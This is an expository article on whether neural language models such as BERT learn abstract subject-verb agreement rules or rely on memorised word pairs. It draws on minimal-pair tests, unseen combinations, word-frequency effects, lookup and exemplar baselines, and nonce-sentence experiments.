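# Unseen word combinations and word frequency as evidence for abstraction in neural language models

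## Subject-verb agreement and what counts as an unseen combination

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words from the words around them. Any grammar it learns comes from its training text, and linguists and computer scientists disagree about what it learns from that text. It may learn abstractions, such as the categories singular and plural and rules that hold for every word in a category. Or it may store a very large record of which particular words occur together, detailed enough to look like grammar most of the time. Researchers try to distinguish these possibilities by testing models on word combinations that never occurred in training and by checking whether accuracy depends on word frequency. Much of this work uses English subject-verb agreement, the rule that a present-tense verb matches its subject in number (the dog barks, the dogs bark).

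A typical test item is "The section [add/adds] nothing". It comes from Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, a study of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The right answer is "adds", and a model could get there in two ways. The training text may have paired "section" with "adds" often and with "add" rarely, so that the model only has to reproduce the imbalance. Or the model may class "section" as singular, class "adds" as singular, and apply a rule that mentions neither word:

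$$\mathrm{NUMBER}(\text{subject}) = \mathrm{NUMBER}(\text{verb})$$

Subject-verb agreement does not depend on the particular words used. If "gorp" is a singular noun, most English speakers will accept "the gorp adds nothing" and reject "the gorp add nothing", even without knowing what a gorp is. A model could choose the correct verb form by applying this rule or by recalling word combinations from its training data. The answer is the same either way, so the test's value as evidence depends on the choice of items.

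### Scoring a model on a minimal pair

The two versions of the sentence form a minimal pair, meaning they differ only in the form being tested. The model passes if it gives the correct version a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

How the experimenter gets the probabilities depends on the kind of model. BERT is a masked model, which learns by filling in blanks, so the experimenter hides the verb ("The section ___ nothing") and compares the probabilities that BERT gives to "add" and "adds" given the words on both sides. BERT can only score a word this way if its vocabulary holds the word as a single unit, so earlier testers had to drop the other verbs. Wei and colleagues trained their own copies of BERT, which let them put any verb form into the vocabulary.

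GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a next-word model and runs from left to right. Here the usual method, which Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, also follow, is to score each whole sentence by adding up the log probability of every word given the words before it:

$$\log P(s) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(w_n \mid w_1 \ldots w_{n-1})$$

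Both sentences open with "The section", so its contribution cancels. The comparison then depends on the probability of each verb form after "The section" and the probability of "nothing" after each verb form.

Why compare two sentences at all, when one could look at the probability of a single sentence, or simply ask the model whether it is grammatical? Asking is unfair, because a model could have the grammar without having learned what the word "grammatical" means. Single probabilities fail for a different reason. Hu and colleagues treat the probability of a sentence as a sum over the messages $m$ it might express and over whether the writer expressed them grammatically ($g = 1$) or made an error ($g = 0$):

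$$P(s) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(s \mid m, g)\, P(g \mid m)\, P(m)$$

A grammatical sentence with an unusual message can easily be less probable than an ungrammatical sentence with a common one. GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people mostly write about one moon. An agreement test therefore keeps the subject fixed and varies the verb, so that both sentences carry nearly the same message. Some linguists consider this test too easy, since people can judge a sentence without seeing its partner. Hu and colleagues accept that the probability of a single sentence is a poor guide to whether it is grammatical. They tested GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B, a much larger model from Meta, and none of their scoring formulas got above 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 means no separation between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and 1 means perfect separation. The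 same models chose correctly in about 80% of minimal pairs. Hu and colleagues' equation predicts that the probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences will overlap, so they do not count the overlap as a failure of grammar.

The pairing does not cancel differences in frequency between the two verb forms, which are sometimes large. For example, "combat", which is also a noun, appears 102 times as often as "combats" in the Wikipedia text that Wei and colleagues used for training. A model biased towards common words will pass or fail such an item for reasons unrelated to the subject.

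### Three hypothetical learners

Wei and colleagues describe three hypothetical learners to turn the question into predictions. The idealised symbolic learner has the categories and the rule, and never misclassifies a word or misreads a sentence. The item-specific learner has no categories such as singular, and knows only which words occurred with which. The symbolic learner with noisy observations has the rule and the categories but sometimes assigns a word to the wrong category. It might produce "the dog run" because it has misclassified "run" as singular, even though it applies the rule correctly.

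| Learner | Unseen subject-verb pairs | Word frequency | Pattern of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idealised symbolic learner | As accurate as on seen pairs | No effect | No errors |
| Item-specific learner | Poor, since the table has no entry | Accuracy falls for rare words and pairs | Errors follow the counts of words and pairs; there are no categories to get wrong |
| Symbolic learner with noisy observations | About as accurate as on seen pairs, if it has classed both words correctly | Accuracy falls for rare words, whose number is harder to learn | Agreement errors occur where the learner has mistaken the number of the subject or the verb, and are no more common than those mistakes |

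Good performance on unseen pairs counts against the item-specific learner but not the other two. An effect of word frequency counts against only the idealised learner. Such an effect is not proof of memorising, because the noisy learner, which has the rule, also predicts it. The last column distinguishes the noisy learner from the others, and its prediction there is demanding. If a model fails on agreement more often than it fails to identify number, its errors cannot all come from having misidentified the number of some words.

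The idea of an item-specific learner comes from an older dispute. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic, in that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They held that rules over symbols explain this, and that networks whose connections merely reflect how often things went together do not. Usage-based linguists such as Bybee instead see grammar as the way a mind organises its experience of language. In the account she gives in *From Usage to Grammar* (2006), each phrase a person meets either strengthens a stored example or becomes a new one, similar examples cluster, and grammatical constructions emerge from the clusters. The two sides also disagreed about children's speech. *Do young children have adult-like syntactic categories?* (Pine, Freudenthal and colleagues, 2013) contrasts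 generativist models, which give children adult-like categories from the earliest observable stage, with constructivist models, which make the early categories narrower.

Bybee's speaker differs from the item-specific learner in the table. Someone who has stored "the chapter adds" and "the paragraph adds" can produce "the section adds" by similarity, without having heard it and without a rule. Linguists call this kind of learner an exemplar model, and Wei and colleagues' scheme has no row for it. A model that beats the item-specific learner has therefore shown that it generalises, but not whether it does so by rule or by similarity. Researchers who study language models are divided in the same way. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (Studdiford and Misra, 2026) describes how some take frequency effects as a sign that models depend on particular words and lack abstract rules,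 while others think abstractions build up from individual examples. Studdiford and Misra themselves think that frequency effects appear in any system that learns statistically, including humans, and so cannot rule out abstraction.

### Three kinds of novelty

"Never seen in training" can describe a pair of words, a sentence or a single word, and experiments on the three support different conclusions.

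An unseen pair consists of a subject and a verb that each occur in the training data but never together, which Wei and colleagues take to mean never in the same sentence. A pair can therefore count as seen without having occurred as subject and verb. For example, "section" and "adds" are a seen pair even if the only sentence with both was about somebody who adds a section. Success on unseen pairs rules out a model that only stores a table of pairs. It does not rule out an exemplar model, or a learner that ignores the subject and picks the more common verb form, which will be right on a good share of items by chance. Other words in the sentence can also reveal the answer. In "two ___ and their dogs ___", the verb must be plural whatever the missing subject noun is.

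This last leak is serious in ordinary text. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports results for a heuristic that looks only at the last word before the verb and predicts the verb number that most often followed that word in training. On a standard collection of about 1.58 million sentences, the heuristic gets 84.7% right, against 66.9% for always choosing the more common number. A high score on natural sentences is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a rule.

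Nonce sentences prevent meaning from giving away the verb's number. They are grammatical but meaningless, and experimenters make them by swapping in unrelated real words, as in "The sheepdog of basic needs providers [review/reviews] a damaging effect". Careful experimenters also remove every other clue to number. Wei and colleagues examined 600 Wikipedia sentences as possible frames and rejected 381 because something besides the subject and verb marked the number. If a model chooses the right verb form once these clues are gone, it must have used the subject. But the subject and verb may still have appeared together in the training data. In *Evaluating Syntactic Abilities of Language Models*, a plain-language account of the same study, Wei and Garrette (2021) give the example of "dogs publish" and "dogs publishes", both so rare that a model is unlikely to have memorised which is more common.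 Only a count of the training data can show whether a pair is new to the model. Failure is also hard to interpret, because people do worse on nonsense sentences too when the subject is far from the verb, though less so than models, according to Chang and Bergen's (2023) survey, *Language Model Behavior*.

Invented words can be used to test combinations that are certain to be unseen. The psychologist Jean Berko introduced this method in 1958 in research on children, using words like "wug". In one of Berko's items, a man "knows how to naz", he does it every day, and the child has to finish the sentence "Every day he ___". A child who answers "nazzes" cannot be repeating something heard before, but *Estimations of child linguistic productivity controlling for vocabulary and sample size* points out that the child might be applying a rule (verb plus -s) or extending the example of "he does".

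A language model also has to get a new word's number from somewhere. The word's ending may reveal it, or a neighbouring word may. For example, "All of the dogs dax" is enough to show that "dax" is a plural verb form. A model that passes such a test can put a new word into a category and use it accordingly, which is more than an unseen pair requires. Studdiford and Misra go further by testing models that accept images as well as text. They add two new words whose spelling the model never sees, and they show the number only in pictures of one creature or several, so the accompanying text gives no clue.

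Failure on an invented word proves little, because the model may have the agreement rule but not know whether the word is singular or plural. The same is true of children, who have the plural rule by the age of two but answer the wug test reliably only from about first grade (Vázquez Martínez and Yang, 2026, *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models*).

### Why most possible pairs never occur

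One might expect unseen pairs of ordinary words to be hard to find in billions of words of text. They are everywhere, because word frequencies are extremely uneven. Zipf's law, after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, describes the pattern: the frequency of a word is roughly proportional to one over its rank, so that the second most common word occurs about half as often as the first and the hundredth about a hundredth as often. Piantadosi (2014), in *Zipf's word frequency law in natural language*, gives the more accurate version

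$$f(r) \propto \frac{1}{(r+\beta)^{\alpha}}, \qquad \alpha \approx 1,\ \beta \approx 2.7$$

and shows that real frequencies depart from even this in systematic ways. The approximation is good enough here. A few words take up most of any text, and a long tail of words hardly occurs. Over 40% of the words in the Brown Corpus, a standard collection of printed American English, appear there exactly once.

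Word pairs are much rarer than single words, because the probability of a pair is roughly the product of two small numbers. In a 133,000-word sample of the *Wall Street Journal*, *Fishing for Exactness* (1996) found that 48% of the distinct words occurred only once, compared with 81% of the distinct two-word sequences. Many possible pairs remain unseen even in much larger samples. Suppose a language has 10,000 nouns and 5,000 verb forms, both following the simple version of Zipf's law, and that any noun can combine with any verb. A noun and a verb form from the middle of their lists then have probabilities of about 0.00002 and 0.00004. In 100 million subject-verb pairs, roughly the number in two billion words, that combination is expected to occur 0.09 times, so the chance that it never occurs is about 91%. Real nouns combine with a narrower range of verbs ("section" is seldom the subject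 of "bark"), so even more of the possible pairs will be missing.

Wei and colleagues found the same thing with real text. They controlled how often 60 verbs appeared in a Wikipedia training corpus of 2.3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), then tested each verb with 200 nouns, 50 from each of four frequency bands. When each verb form occurred in 100 training sentences, about 95% of the test sentences contained an unseen noun-verb pair. At 10,000 training sentences per form, about half still did.

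A speaker who follows a rule would also leave gaps of this kind. *Ontogeny and phylogeny of language* (Yang, 2013) shows this with "a" and "the", which can both precede almost any singular noun. Young children use only 20–40% of their nouns with both words, which some researchers had taken as a sign that they memorise phrases. The figure is also low, at 25%, in the Brown Corpus, which consists of professional writing. Yang used Zipf's law and the sample size to calculate how much of this overlap to expect from a speaker who combines articles and nouns freely, and the prediction closely matched both the children and the corpus. A simulated memoriser, which could only reuse noun phrases stored from 1.1 million utterances addressed to children, produced less overlap than each child did. Vázquez Martínez and Yang have since run a similar test on 45 language models, and also measured whether the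 models' choice of "a" or "the" suits the conversation. None of the models trained on a child-sized amount of text matched children on both measures, but two trained on far more text did.

The skew in word frequency leaves many subject-verb pairs unseen, but these pairs are a biased sample. A pair is usually unseen because one of its words is rare, so the unseen items in a test contain rarer words, on average, than the seen ones. Unless the experimenter holds word frequency constant, a drop in accuracy on unseen pairs may come entirely from the rarity of the words. Even the noisy symbolic learner, which has the agreement rule, would show this drop.

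## How a lookup learner would score, and how far trained models are from it

An item-specific learner can often choose the right verb form on an agreement test from its counts alone, so a model's success is evidence of abstraction only if the model scores higher than such a learner would. To measure that baseline, Wei and colleagues built two crude memorisers from the Wikipedia text on which they trained BERT, and tested all three on the same sentences.

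### Two baselines, worked by hand

The verb-frequency baseline ignores the subject. Given the two forms of a verb, it picks the one that is more frequent in the training text:

$$\hat{v} = \arg\max_{v} P(v)$$

The notation means "the $v$ for which $P(v)$ is largest". The pair-lookup baseline does use the subject $s$, and picks the verb form that occurred with it more often:

$$\hat{v} = \arg\max_{v} P(s, v)$$

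Suppose the whole training text consists of 28 sentences:

| Sentence | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| The dog barks | 8 |
| The dogs bark | 12 |
| The cat sleeps | 5 |
| The cats sleep | 3 |

The test item is "The cat [bark/barks]". The verb-frequency baseline wrongly picks "bark" because it occurred 12 times and "barks" only 8. The pair-lookup baseline has to guess because "cat" never occurred with either form. A learner with a singular class that contains "cat", "dog", "barks" and "sleeps" picks "barks".

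That learner couldn't get its class from these 28 sentences, because "cat" and "dog" have no verb in common and nothing else in the counts groups them. It would need more text, in which both nouns follow "a" or come before "is", or it would have to use the -s on "dogs" and "cats". So even the learner with categories depends on co-occurrence to determine which words belong in them.

The pair-lookup baseline is always right on sentences it has already seen. The verb-frequency baseline is right about "the dogs bark" and "the cat sleeps" and wrong about the other two, an error rate of 50%. It will get half wrong on any test that uses the two forms of each verb equally often, because it always picks the same form of a given verb. On a test that repeats the 28 sentences as they occurred, it makes 11 errors, or 39%. This heuristic does better on ordinary text because the more common form is by definition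 the one that writers need more often.

### The 2021 comparison

This kind of test needs a model whose training text the experimenter can search. The original BERT was trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books that is no longer public. Wei and colleagues therefore trained their own BERT on Wikipedia alone, and it scored within four points of the original on each of eight standard language tasks.

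They tested it on two sets of sentences. The natural set has 23,298 sentences from Wikipedia, which Linzen and colleagues had collected in 2016, with 176 different verbs. The nonce set combines every noun on a list of 200, singular and plural, with each of 336 verbs in each of 56 sentence frames:

$$200 \times 2 \times 336 \times 56 = 7{,}526{,}400$$

Half of these sentences need a singular verb and half a plural one. Wei and colleagues then split both sets by whether the subject and verb had ever shared a sentence in the training text. The error rates, in per cent, were:

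| | Natural, seen pairs | Natural, unseen pairs | Nonce, seen pairs | Nonce, unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb-frequency baseline | 39.1 | 39.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Pair-lookup baseline | 22.9 | 50.0 | 41.2 | 50.0 |
| BERT | 3.3 | 8.8 | 15.6 | 17.6 |

BERT makes far fewer errors than either baseline in every column, but how much that proves depends on which baseline it is compared with. On unseen natural pairs, the fair comparison for BERT's error of 8.8 is 39.0, the error of a memoriser that picks the more common verb form when it has no record of the pair. The pair-lookup baseline's error of 50.0 is what random guessing would produce.

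Simple heuristics can beat even the 39.0% error rate. Of the natural sentences, 16,232 need a plural verb and 7,064 a singular one, so always answering with the plural form gives an error rate of 30.3%. The heuristic described earlier, which uses only the last word before the verb, errs on 15.3% of a larger collection of ordinary sentences. Neither figure separates seen pairs from unseen ones, so the comparison with BERT's 8.8% is loose. But it suggests that BERT's lead over the best simple heuristic on natural text is closer to a factor of two than to the table's factor of four.

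The pair-lookup baseline is weak for a different reason. It made no errors on familiar pairs in the toy corpus, but here it gets 22.9% of seen natural pairs and 41.2% of seen nonce pairs wrong. This is probably because a pair counts as seen if any sentence contains both words, so "We will add a section" is evidence for "section" with "add", which is the wrong form after a singular subject. Such sentences are common because the plural form of an English verb is also the form that follows "to" and "will". Many of the 336 verbs, such as "fish", "combat" and "market", are also nouns. A lookup learner that counted only real subjects with their own verbs would do better on seen pairs, but it would still have no evidence about unseen ones.

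The baseline does have one advantage over BERT, because the formula for $P(s, v)$ takes the subject as given, whereas BERT has to find it. In "The sheepdog of basic needs providers ___ a damaging effect", the nearest noun is "providers", so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would wrongly choose a plural verb. BERT's error rate on nonce sentences does not rise steadily with the number of distracting phrases between subject and verb. It is 15.2% with one such phrase and 13.0% with four.

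Wei and colleagues do not say in the main text or the appendix how they scored ties. This matters because the pair-lookup baseline ties on almost every unseen pair. Its error rate of exactly 50.0% fits a rule that counts each tie as half an error or breaks ties at random. The rate also implies that neither verb form had occurred with the subject. If only the correct form had been missing, the baseline would sometimes have found the incorrect one in its table, and its error rate would have risen above 50%.

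BERT's error rate rises from 3.3% on seen natural pairs to 8.8% on unseen ones. Wei and colleagues call this increase of 5.5 percentage points minimal beside what a naive item-specific learner would lose, but it also makes the error rate 2.7 times as high. The difference in points is the better measure of whether BERT is a lookup table, because a lookup table should fall all the way to its fallback score on unseen pairs. The ratio is more telling about whether BERT is an idealised symbolic learner, since such a learner should not get worse at all. On nonce sentences, the error rate rises by only 2.0 points, to 1.1 times the rate on seen pairs.

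The error rates for natural sentences with seen and unseen word pairs, 3.3% and 8.8%, cannot be averaged to get the overall rate. Wei and colleagues report 3.2% for all natural sentences, which is lower than any weighted average of the two, even allowing for rounding. The split and the total must come from slightly different sets of sentences or different training runs. Similarly, a table in their appendix gives a 17.9% error rate on 10.2 million nonce sentences, while the main text gives 16.8% on 7.5 million. These discrepancies are too small to threaten the comparison with the baselines, but they make it impossible to work out how many natural sentences had unseen pairs, which is needed to put a margin of error on the 8.8%.

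### Does having seen the pair matter at all?

Wei and colleagues trained BERT without withholding any pairs for this comparison, then checked which pairs happened to be missing from the training data. BERT's extra errors on those pairs might therefore come from the rarity of the words rather than the novelty of the pair.

The table rules out one version of this explanation. The verb-frequency baseline scores 39.1 on seen natural pairs and 39.0 on unseen ones, so the correct verb form is the less common of the two about equally often in both groups. The groups may still differ in how rare the verb is overall. They may also differ because the test sentences and the training text both come from Wikipedia, so BERT could have read some of the sentences with seen pairs in training, but none of those with unseen pairs.

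An appendix to the same study has a much better test, and it deserves more attention than it has had. It uses the copies of BERT for which Wei and colleagues fixed how often 60 verbs appeared, with singular and plural forms in equal numbers. Within one copy, every one of these verb forms is equally frequent, so a seen pair and an unseen pair no longer differ in how common the verb is. These are the error rates on nonce sentences, in per cent:

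| Training sentences per verb form | Seen pairs | Unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.7 | 45.1 |
| 100 | 20.9 | 23.7 |
| 1,000 | 20.4 | 20.0 |
| 10,000 | 15.4 | 14.5 |

The gap between seen and unseen pairs almost disappears. It is at most 2.8 points in every copy that saw each form ten times or more, and in two of those copies BERT did slightly better on the unseen pairs. In the copies that saw only one or three sentences per form, BERT was guessing, and there were too few seen pairs for a useful comparison. The nouns in the seen pairs are still more common on average, but BERT was no more accurate on common nouns than on rare ones, so this should make little difference.

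This is stronger evidence against a table of pairs than the main result is. A learner that relies on stored pairs must do better on those pairs, but BERT did almost no better on pairs that had appeared in its training data. However, many of these pairs will have occurred only once or twice, and not always as subject and verb, so the test is insensitive to any memory BERT has for very frequent combinations such as "dogs bark". The breakdown also covers only nonce sentences, so it is still unknown whether the 5.5-point rise on natural sentences would vanish in the same way.

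Natural sentences also often contain clues to the verb form other than the subject. If the sentences that Wei and colleagues screened for frames are typical, a model can succeed on nearly two thirds of the natural set without using the subject, so BERT's 8.8% doesn't measure agreement alone. The 17.6% for unseen pairs in nonce sentences is a better measure, because the subject is the only clue there and a memoriser of either kind can do no better than chance.

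That figure is well below 50% but also far from perfect. One author took the same kind of test on 154 of the nonce sentences and got 153 right. A model that applied the rule to 65% of the items and picked the more common verb form on the other 35% would get half of that 35% wrong, for an error rate of 17.5%. Nothing shows that BERT works this way, although its errors are concentrated on verbs whose competing form is much more common. The arithmetic shows only that a model with this score could still rely on item-specific habits for many items, alongside a rule.

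### Memorisers that generalise

Both baselines are cruder than any memoriser a linguist would defend. The simplest improvement is to look up the pair and, if there is no record of it, fall back on the frequency of the verb. Computational linguists call this backing off. If few seen pairs end in a tie, the table above implies error rates of 22.9% and 39.0% on natural sentences, and 41.2% and 50.0% on nonce sentences. BERT's error rates are well below all four. On the toy corpus, backing off replaces a guess about "The cat [bark/barks]" with a wrong answer.

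Counting longer strings helps only a little. *BLiMPPI* (2026), a collection of minimal pairs in several languages, includes scores for n-gram models, which predict each word from counts of short sequences. It tests polarity items, words like "ever" that need a negative or similar context ("nobody has ever left" is fine, "somebody has ever left" is not). The n-gram models were correct on 63.2% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%. The number does not transfer to agreement, which is a different construction, but it gives an idea of how well counting alone does in a recent study.

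Exemplar models are a much more serious rival. When the pair is missing, backing off discards the subject. An exemplar model instead looks for stored subjects that resemble it and borrows their verbs. In a simple version, each verb form collects its counts with every stored subject $s'$, weighted by how similar $s'$ is to the subject in question:

$$\mathrm{score}(v \mid s) = \sum_{s'} \mathrm{sim}(s, s')\, C(s', v)$$

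Suppose that "cat" in the toy corpus has a similarity of 0.5 to "dog" and 0.1 to "dogs". Then "barks" scores 0.5 × 8 = 4.0 and "bark" scores 0.1 × 12 = 1.2. The model correctly picks "barks", even though the pair is not in its corpus. It uses only 28 stored sentences and a similarity measure, with no singular class or rule.

An exemplar model gets agreement right only if its similarity measure already reflects grammatical number. If similarity reflected only what the words refer to, "cat" might be as close to "dogs" as to "dog", say 0.5 to each. "Bark" would then score 6.0 against 4.0 for "barks", and the model would choose the wrong form. With these counts, "cat" has to be more than one and a half times as similar to "dog" as to "dogs" for the model to choose correctly.

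Ambridge (2019), in *Against stored abstractions*, defends an extreme version of the idea for children. In this account, speakers store the examples they hear but no separate abstractions. They handle new forms on the spot, by analogy across many stored examples, each weighted by its similarity to the target "with regard to the task at hand". One of Ambridge's arguments is that nobody can state the abstractions correctly. A rule for the English past tense has to allow "netted" and "bet" but exclude "setted" and "jet", and every attempted rule allows too many forms or too few.

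The toy corpus illustrates an objection from Demuth and Johnson, whose commentary Studdiford and Misra discuss. They argued that a learner needs a way to divide experience into comparable units and a function for comparing them, and that both probably require abstraction. For agreement, "the task at hand" has to specify that number is the relevant feature, and a learner who knows that is already close to having the category.

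Adger's *Syntax and the failure of analogical generalisation* makes a related argument from sentence structure. "Anson kept the picture in the shed" has two meanings: Anson stored the picture there, or he held on to the picture that was there. "Which shed did Anson keep the picture in?" has only the first. A learner who formed the question by analogy with the statement's surface form, and with other pairs of statements and questions, would expect both meanings. To rule out the second, the learner has to represent that "in the shed" is part of a larger noun phrase in that reading, which the string of words does not show. Adger concludes that analogy without abstract structure cannot work for syntax.

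Adger's argument bears on how a model finds the subject, but not on how it then chooses the verb. A model that picks the right verb after "the sheepdog of basic needs providers" must have some way of finding "sheepdog", and resemblance between strings of words does not seem enough. But it could find the subject using abstract structure and then choose the verb by similarity to other subjects. Wei and colleagues allow for this in a footnote, where they leave open whether their item-specific learner, which by definition has no abstract notion of number, has other abstractions such as the notion of a subject.

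Replying to critics in *Abstractions made of exemplars*, Ambridge (2020) concedes that the choice between exemplars and abstractions is something of a false dichotomy. In the revised account, speakers still store everything they hear, but they re-represent it at several levels of abstraction, and Ambridge names BERT and GPT-3 as simulations of this process. Traditional grammatical categories become human-readable approximations. We would expect BERT's score on unseen pairs if this account were right, but also if BERT had learned a rule and sometimes misclassified words, so we cannot use accuracy to decide between the two views.

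Studdiford and Misra offer their own results as an example of what a suitable similarity function might look like. When they taught a model a new noun from pictures of a single creature, the noun's internal representation moved towards those of known singular nouns. The similarity came from what the model had learned from other nouns, not from spelling or context. Whether to call that region of the model's internal space a category or a set of exemplars is partly a matter of terminology. Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, suspect that the distinction may be ill-defined for networks, because what a network knows about a word's class is part of what it knows about the word.

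A rule and a similarity measure give the same answers when a pattern has almost no exceptions, so subject-verb agreement is a poor test of which one a model uses. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024) makes this point against earlier work that took success on unseen subject-verb pairs as a sign of rules. The paper instead studies how English makes nouns from adjectives. This process is regular for some endings ("available" gives "availability", "selfish" gives "selfishness") but variable for others, such as "-ive" and "-ous", where the two accounts can disagree.

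They studied GPT-J, a 2021 model trained on a large public text collection called the Pile. They also trained two much simpler models on the relevant words from the same text. One builds rules by merging what similar words have in common, and the other is an exemplar model of the kind described above. They gave all three models 50 invented adjectives, such as "tegornable" and "cormasive", for each of four endings, and recorded whether each model preferred the noun in "-ity" or the one in "-ness".

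On the regular endings, the rule model and the exemplar model made identical predictions, so they matched GPT-J equally well. On the variable endings, the exemplar model came closer, agreeing with GPT-J on 68.8% of the "-ive" adjectives, against 66.2% for the best rule model, and on 70.3% of the "-ous" adjectives, against 65.7%. Hofmann and colleagues call this a much better match, which seems overstated, since the difference for "-ive" is not statistically significant and neither model predicts GPT-J's choices very well.

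Their second argument also covers the regular endings. GPT-J preferred the attested noun to its unattested rival more strongly when that noun was frequent in the training text, even for adjectives with endings like "-ish", which almost always take "-ness". They argue that if GPT-J built these nouns by rule, the frequency of the individual noun should make no difference. The finding is good evidence that GPT-J stores individual words. It is weaker evidence that GPT-J has no rule, because a model with both a rule and a memory for common words would behave the same way, and training a model to predict real text encourages it to remember which words people use.

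### Newer models with open training data

Nobody seems to have repeated the seen/unseen comparison on a large model from 2025 or 2026. The comparison requires access to the model's complete training text, which the developers of the strongest models do not publish. The closest studies use small models that the experimenters trained themselves.

Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025), in *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, trained GPT-2-style models on Wikipedia text or on transcripts of adults talking to children. For English each training set had 4.3 million words, less than one five-hundredth of what Wei and colleagues used. Their test reverses the usual minimal pair. The verb stays the same and the subject changes, as in "the [resident/residents] awaits", and they compare the probability of the verb $v$ after the matching subject ($c^{+}$)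 with its probability after the mismatched one ($c^{-}$):

$$\Delta P(v \mid c) = \log P(v \mid c^{+}) - \log P(v \mid c^{-})$$

Both versions contain the same verb form, so the verb-frequency baseline can only tie, and a preference for common forms cannot explain any part of a model's score above 50%. Padovani and colleagues also drew their nouns and verbs from ten frequency bands and used only words that occur in both kinds of training text.

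On English items with Wikipedia vocabulary, models trained on Wikipedia were right 75% of the time and models trained on speech to children 63%. French models trained on Wikipedia did best, at 88%. Padovani and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in $\Delta P$ they could predict from the frequencies of the verb and the two nouns. More accurate models tended to depend less on frequency, as expected if accuracy comes from abstraction, but the correlation was weak (−0.34, p = 0.10) and each language had at most ten nouns and ten verbs. They controlled word frequency but did not sort the pairs into seen and unseen, so their scores do not directly measure how the models handle unseen pairs.

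Hobbs and McCoy (2026), in *Collocational bootstrapping*, control novelty by designing the training text so that certain nouns and verbs never share a sentence. The unseen pairs are therefore not just the rare ones.

Two studies of larger models with public training text suggest that a repetition would again find a mixture. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) notes that language models have trouble with agreement mainly in structures that are also hard for people, but are not uniformly worse on those structures. It raises the possibility that the models rely on more specific patterns or surface heuristics rather than a general rule. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Pythia often preferred the wrong form among verbs to which it gave a low probability in either form, but never among high-probability verbs.

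These errors rarely show up in text that Pythia writes, because a model seldom chooses an improbable verb unless the user raises the temperature, a setting that gives unlikely words a better chance. A minimal-pair test makes the model choose between two forms of a verb it would not have used, so it can expose agreement errors that a reader of the model's own writing would almost never see.

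## Tests with meaningless sentences and invented words

Meaning and familiar word combinations can help a model find the subject of a sentence. In "The dog near the parks barks", a model could match "barks" with "dog" because parks do not bark, or because it has very likely read "dog barks" before. It could then choose the right verb form without knowing how prepositional phrases work. Nonce sentences remove both cues. In "The gift in the origins reflects", a gift is no more likely to reflect than an origin is, and the model is unlikely to have read the phrase before, so it must rely on the sentence's structure.

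Gulordava and colleagues applied this method to neural language models in 2018. They took real sentences, replaced each content word with a random word of the same class and form, and tested an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one word at a time. The LSTM chose the right verb form in 74.1% of the English sentences. Goldberg (2019) gave BERT the same test in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, and it got 83% right. The two scores are only loosely comparable because BERT also uses the words after the verb and was trained on more text.

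BERT got about 97% of natural sentences from Wikipedia right. The 14-point gap is more serious than it looks, because the natural sentences should have been harder to parse. Each had at least one attractor, a noun that differs in number from the subject and can draw the verb into the wrong form ("parks" in the example above). Of the 383 nonce sentences, 311 had none. Wikipedia was also part of BERT's training text, so BERT may have gotten some of the natural sentences right by remembering them.

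Goldberg concluded that BERT shows real syntactic generalisation. That seems fair for nonce sentences without attractors, where its 84% accuracy is far above chance. But only 63 nonce sentences had one attractor, and only nine had two. BERT got 81% of the 63 right, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

### Nine sentence structures

Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022) ran a much larger test in *Does BERT really agree?*. They used nine sentence structures and compared BERT's accuracy on three sets of sentences. Marvin and Linzen wrote the first in 2018, with a small vocabulary and sensible meanings. The second consisted of Wikipedia sentences from BERT's training text with the same sequences of word classes. The third was a nonce set with random words in every position, in which any noun between the subject and the verb had the opposite number from the subject. Each set had 10,000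 sentences, half singular and half plural, so guessing scores 50%.

| Structure | Example with the tested verb | Attractor between subject and verb | BERT on nonce sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sentence | The boy [laughs/laugh] | No | Little drop |
| Two verbs joined by "and" | The boy smiles and [laughs/laugh] | No | Little drop |
| Inside an object relative clause | The mouse that the cats [chase/chases] runs | No | Little drop |
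| The same without "that" | The mouse the cats [chase/chases] runs | No | Little drop |
| Clause after a verb like "knows" | The boy knows the girls [play/plays] | No | Drops, but recovers if "that" is added |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The plate near the glasses [breaks/break] | Yes | Close to 50% |
| Across a subject relative clause | The cat that chases the mice [runs/run] | Yes | Close to 50% |
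| Across an object relative clause | The mouse that the cats chase [runs/run] | Yes | Close to 50% |
| The same without "that" | The mouse the cats chase [runs/run] | Yes | Close to 50% |

BERT did well on all nine structures when the sentences made sense. On nonce sentences, it kept most of its accuracy when the subject and verb were next to each other in the same clause, except in the clause after "knows". Lasri and colleagues traced this exception to an ambiguity. After "The boy knows the", BERT may expect an object, as in "The boy knows the mathematics lessons". Adding "that" after "knows" removed both the ambiguity and the larger drop in accuracy.

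BERT scored 50% on the attractor sentences. It seems to have failed to identify the subject, or to have matched the verb to the subject in some sentences and to the attractor in others. If it had always matched the verb to the nearest noun, it would have scored 0%.

To find out which words BERT depended on, Lasri and colleagues went back to the Wikipedia sentences and replaced one word at a time with a random word of the same class. Accuracy hardly changed in sentences without an attractor. In sentences with one, replacing the subject noun had little effect, and replacing the attractor had a limited effect. Accuracy fell most when they replaced the verb itself or a word close to it, even when that word belonged to the relative clause and was irrelevant to agreement.

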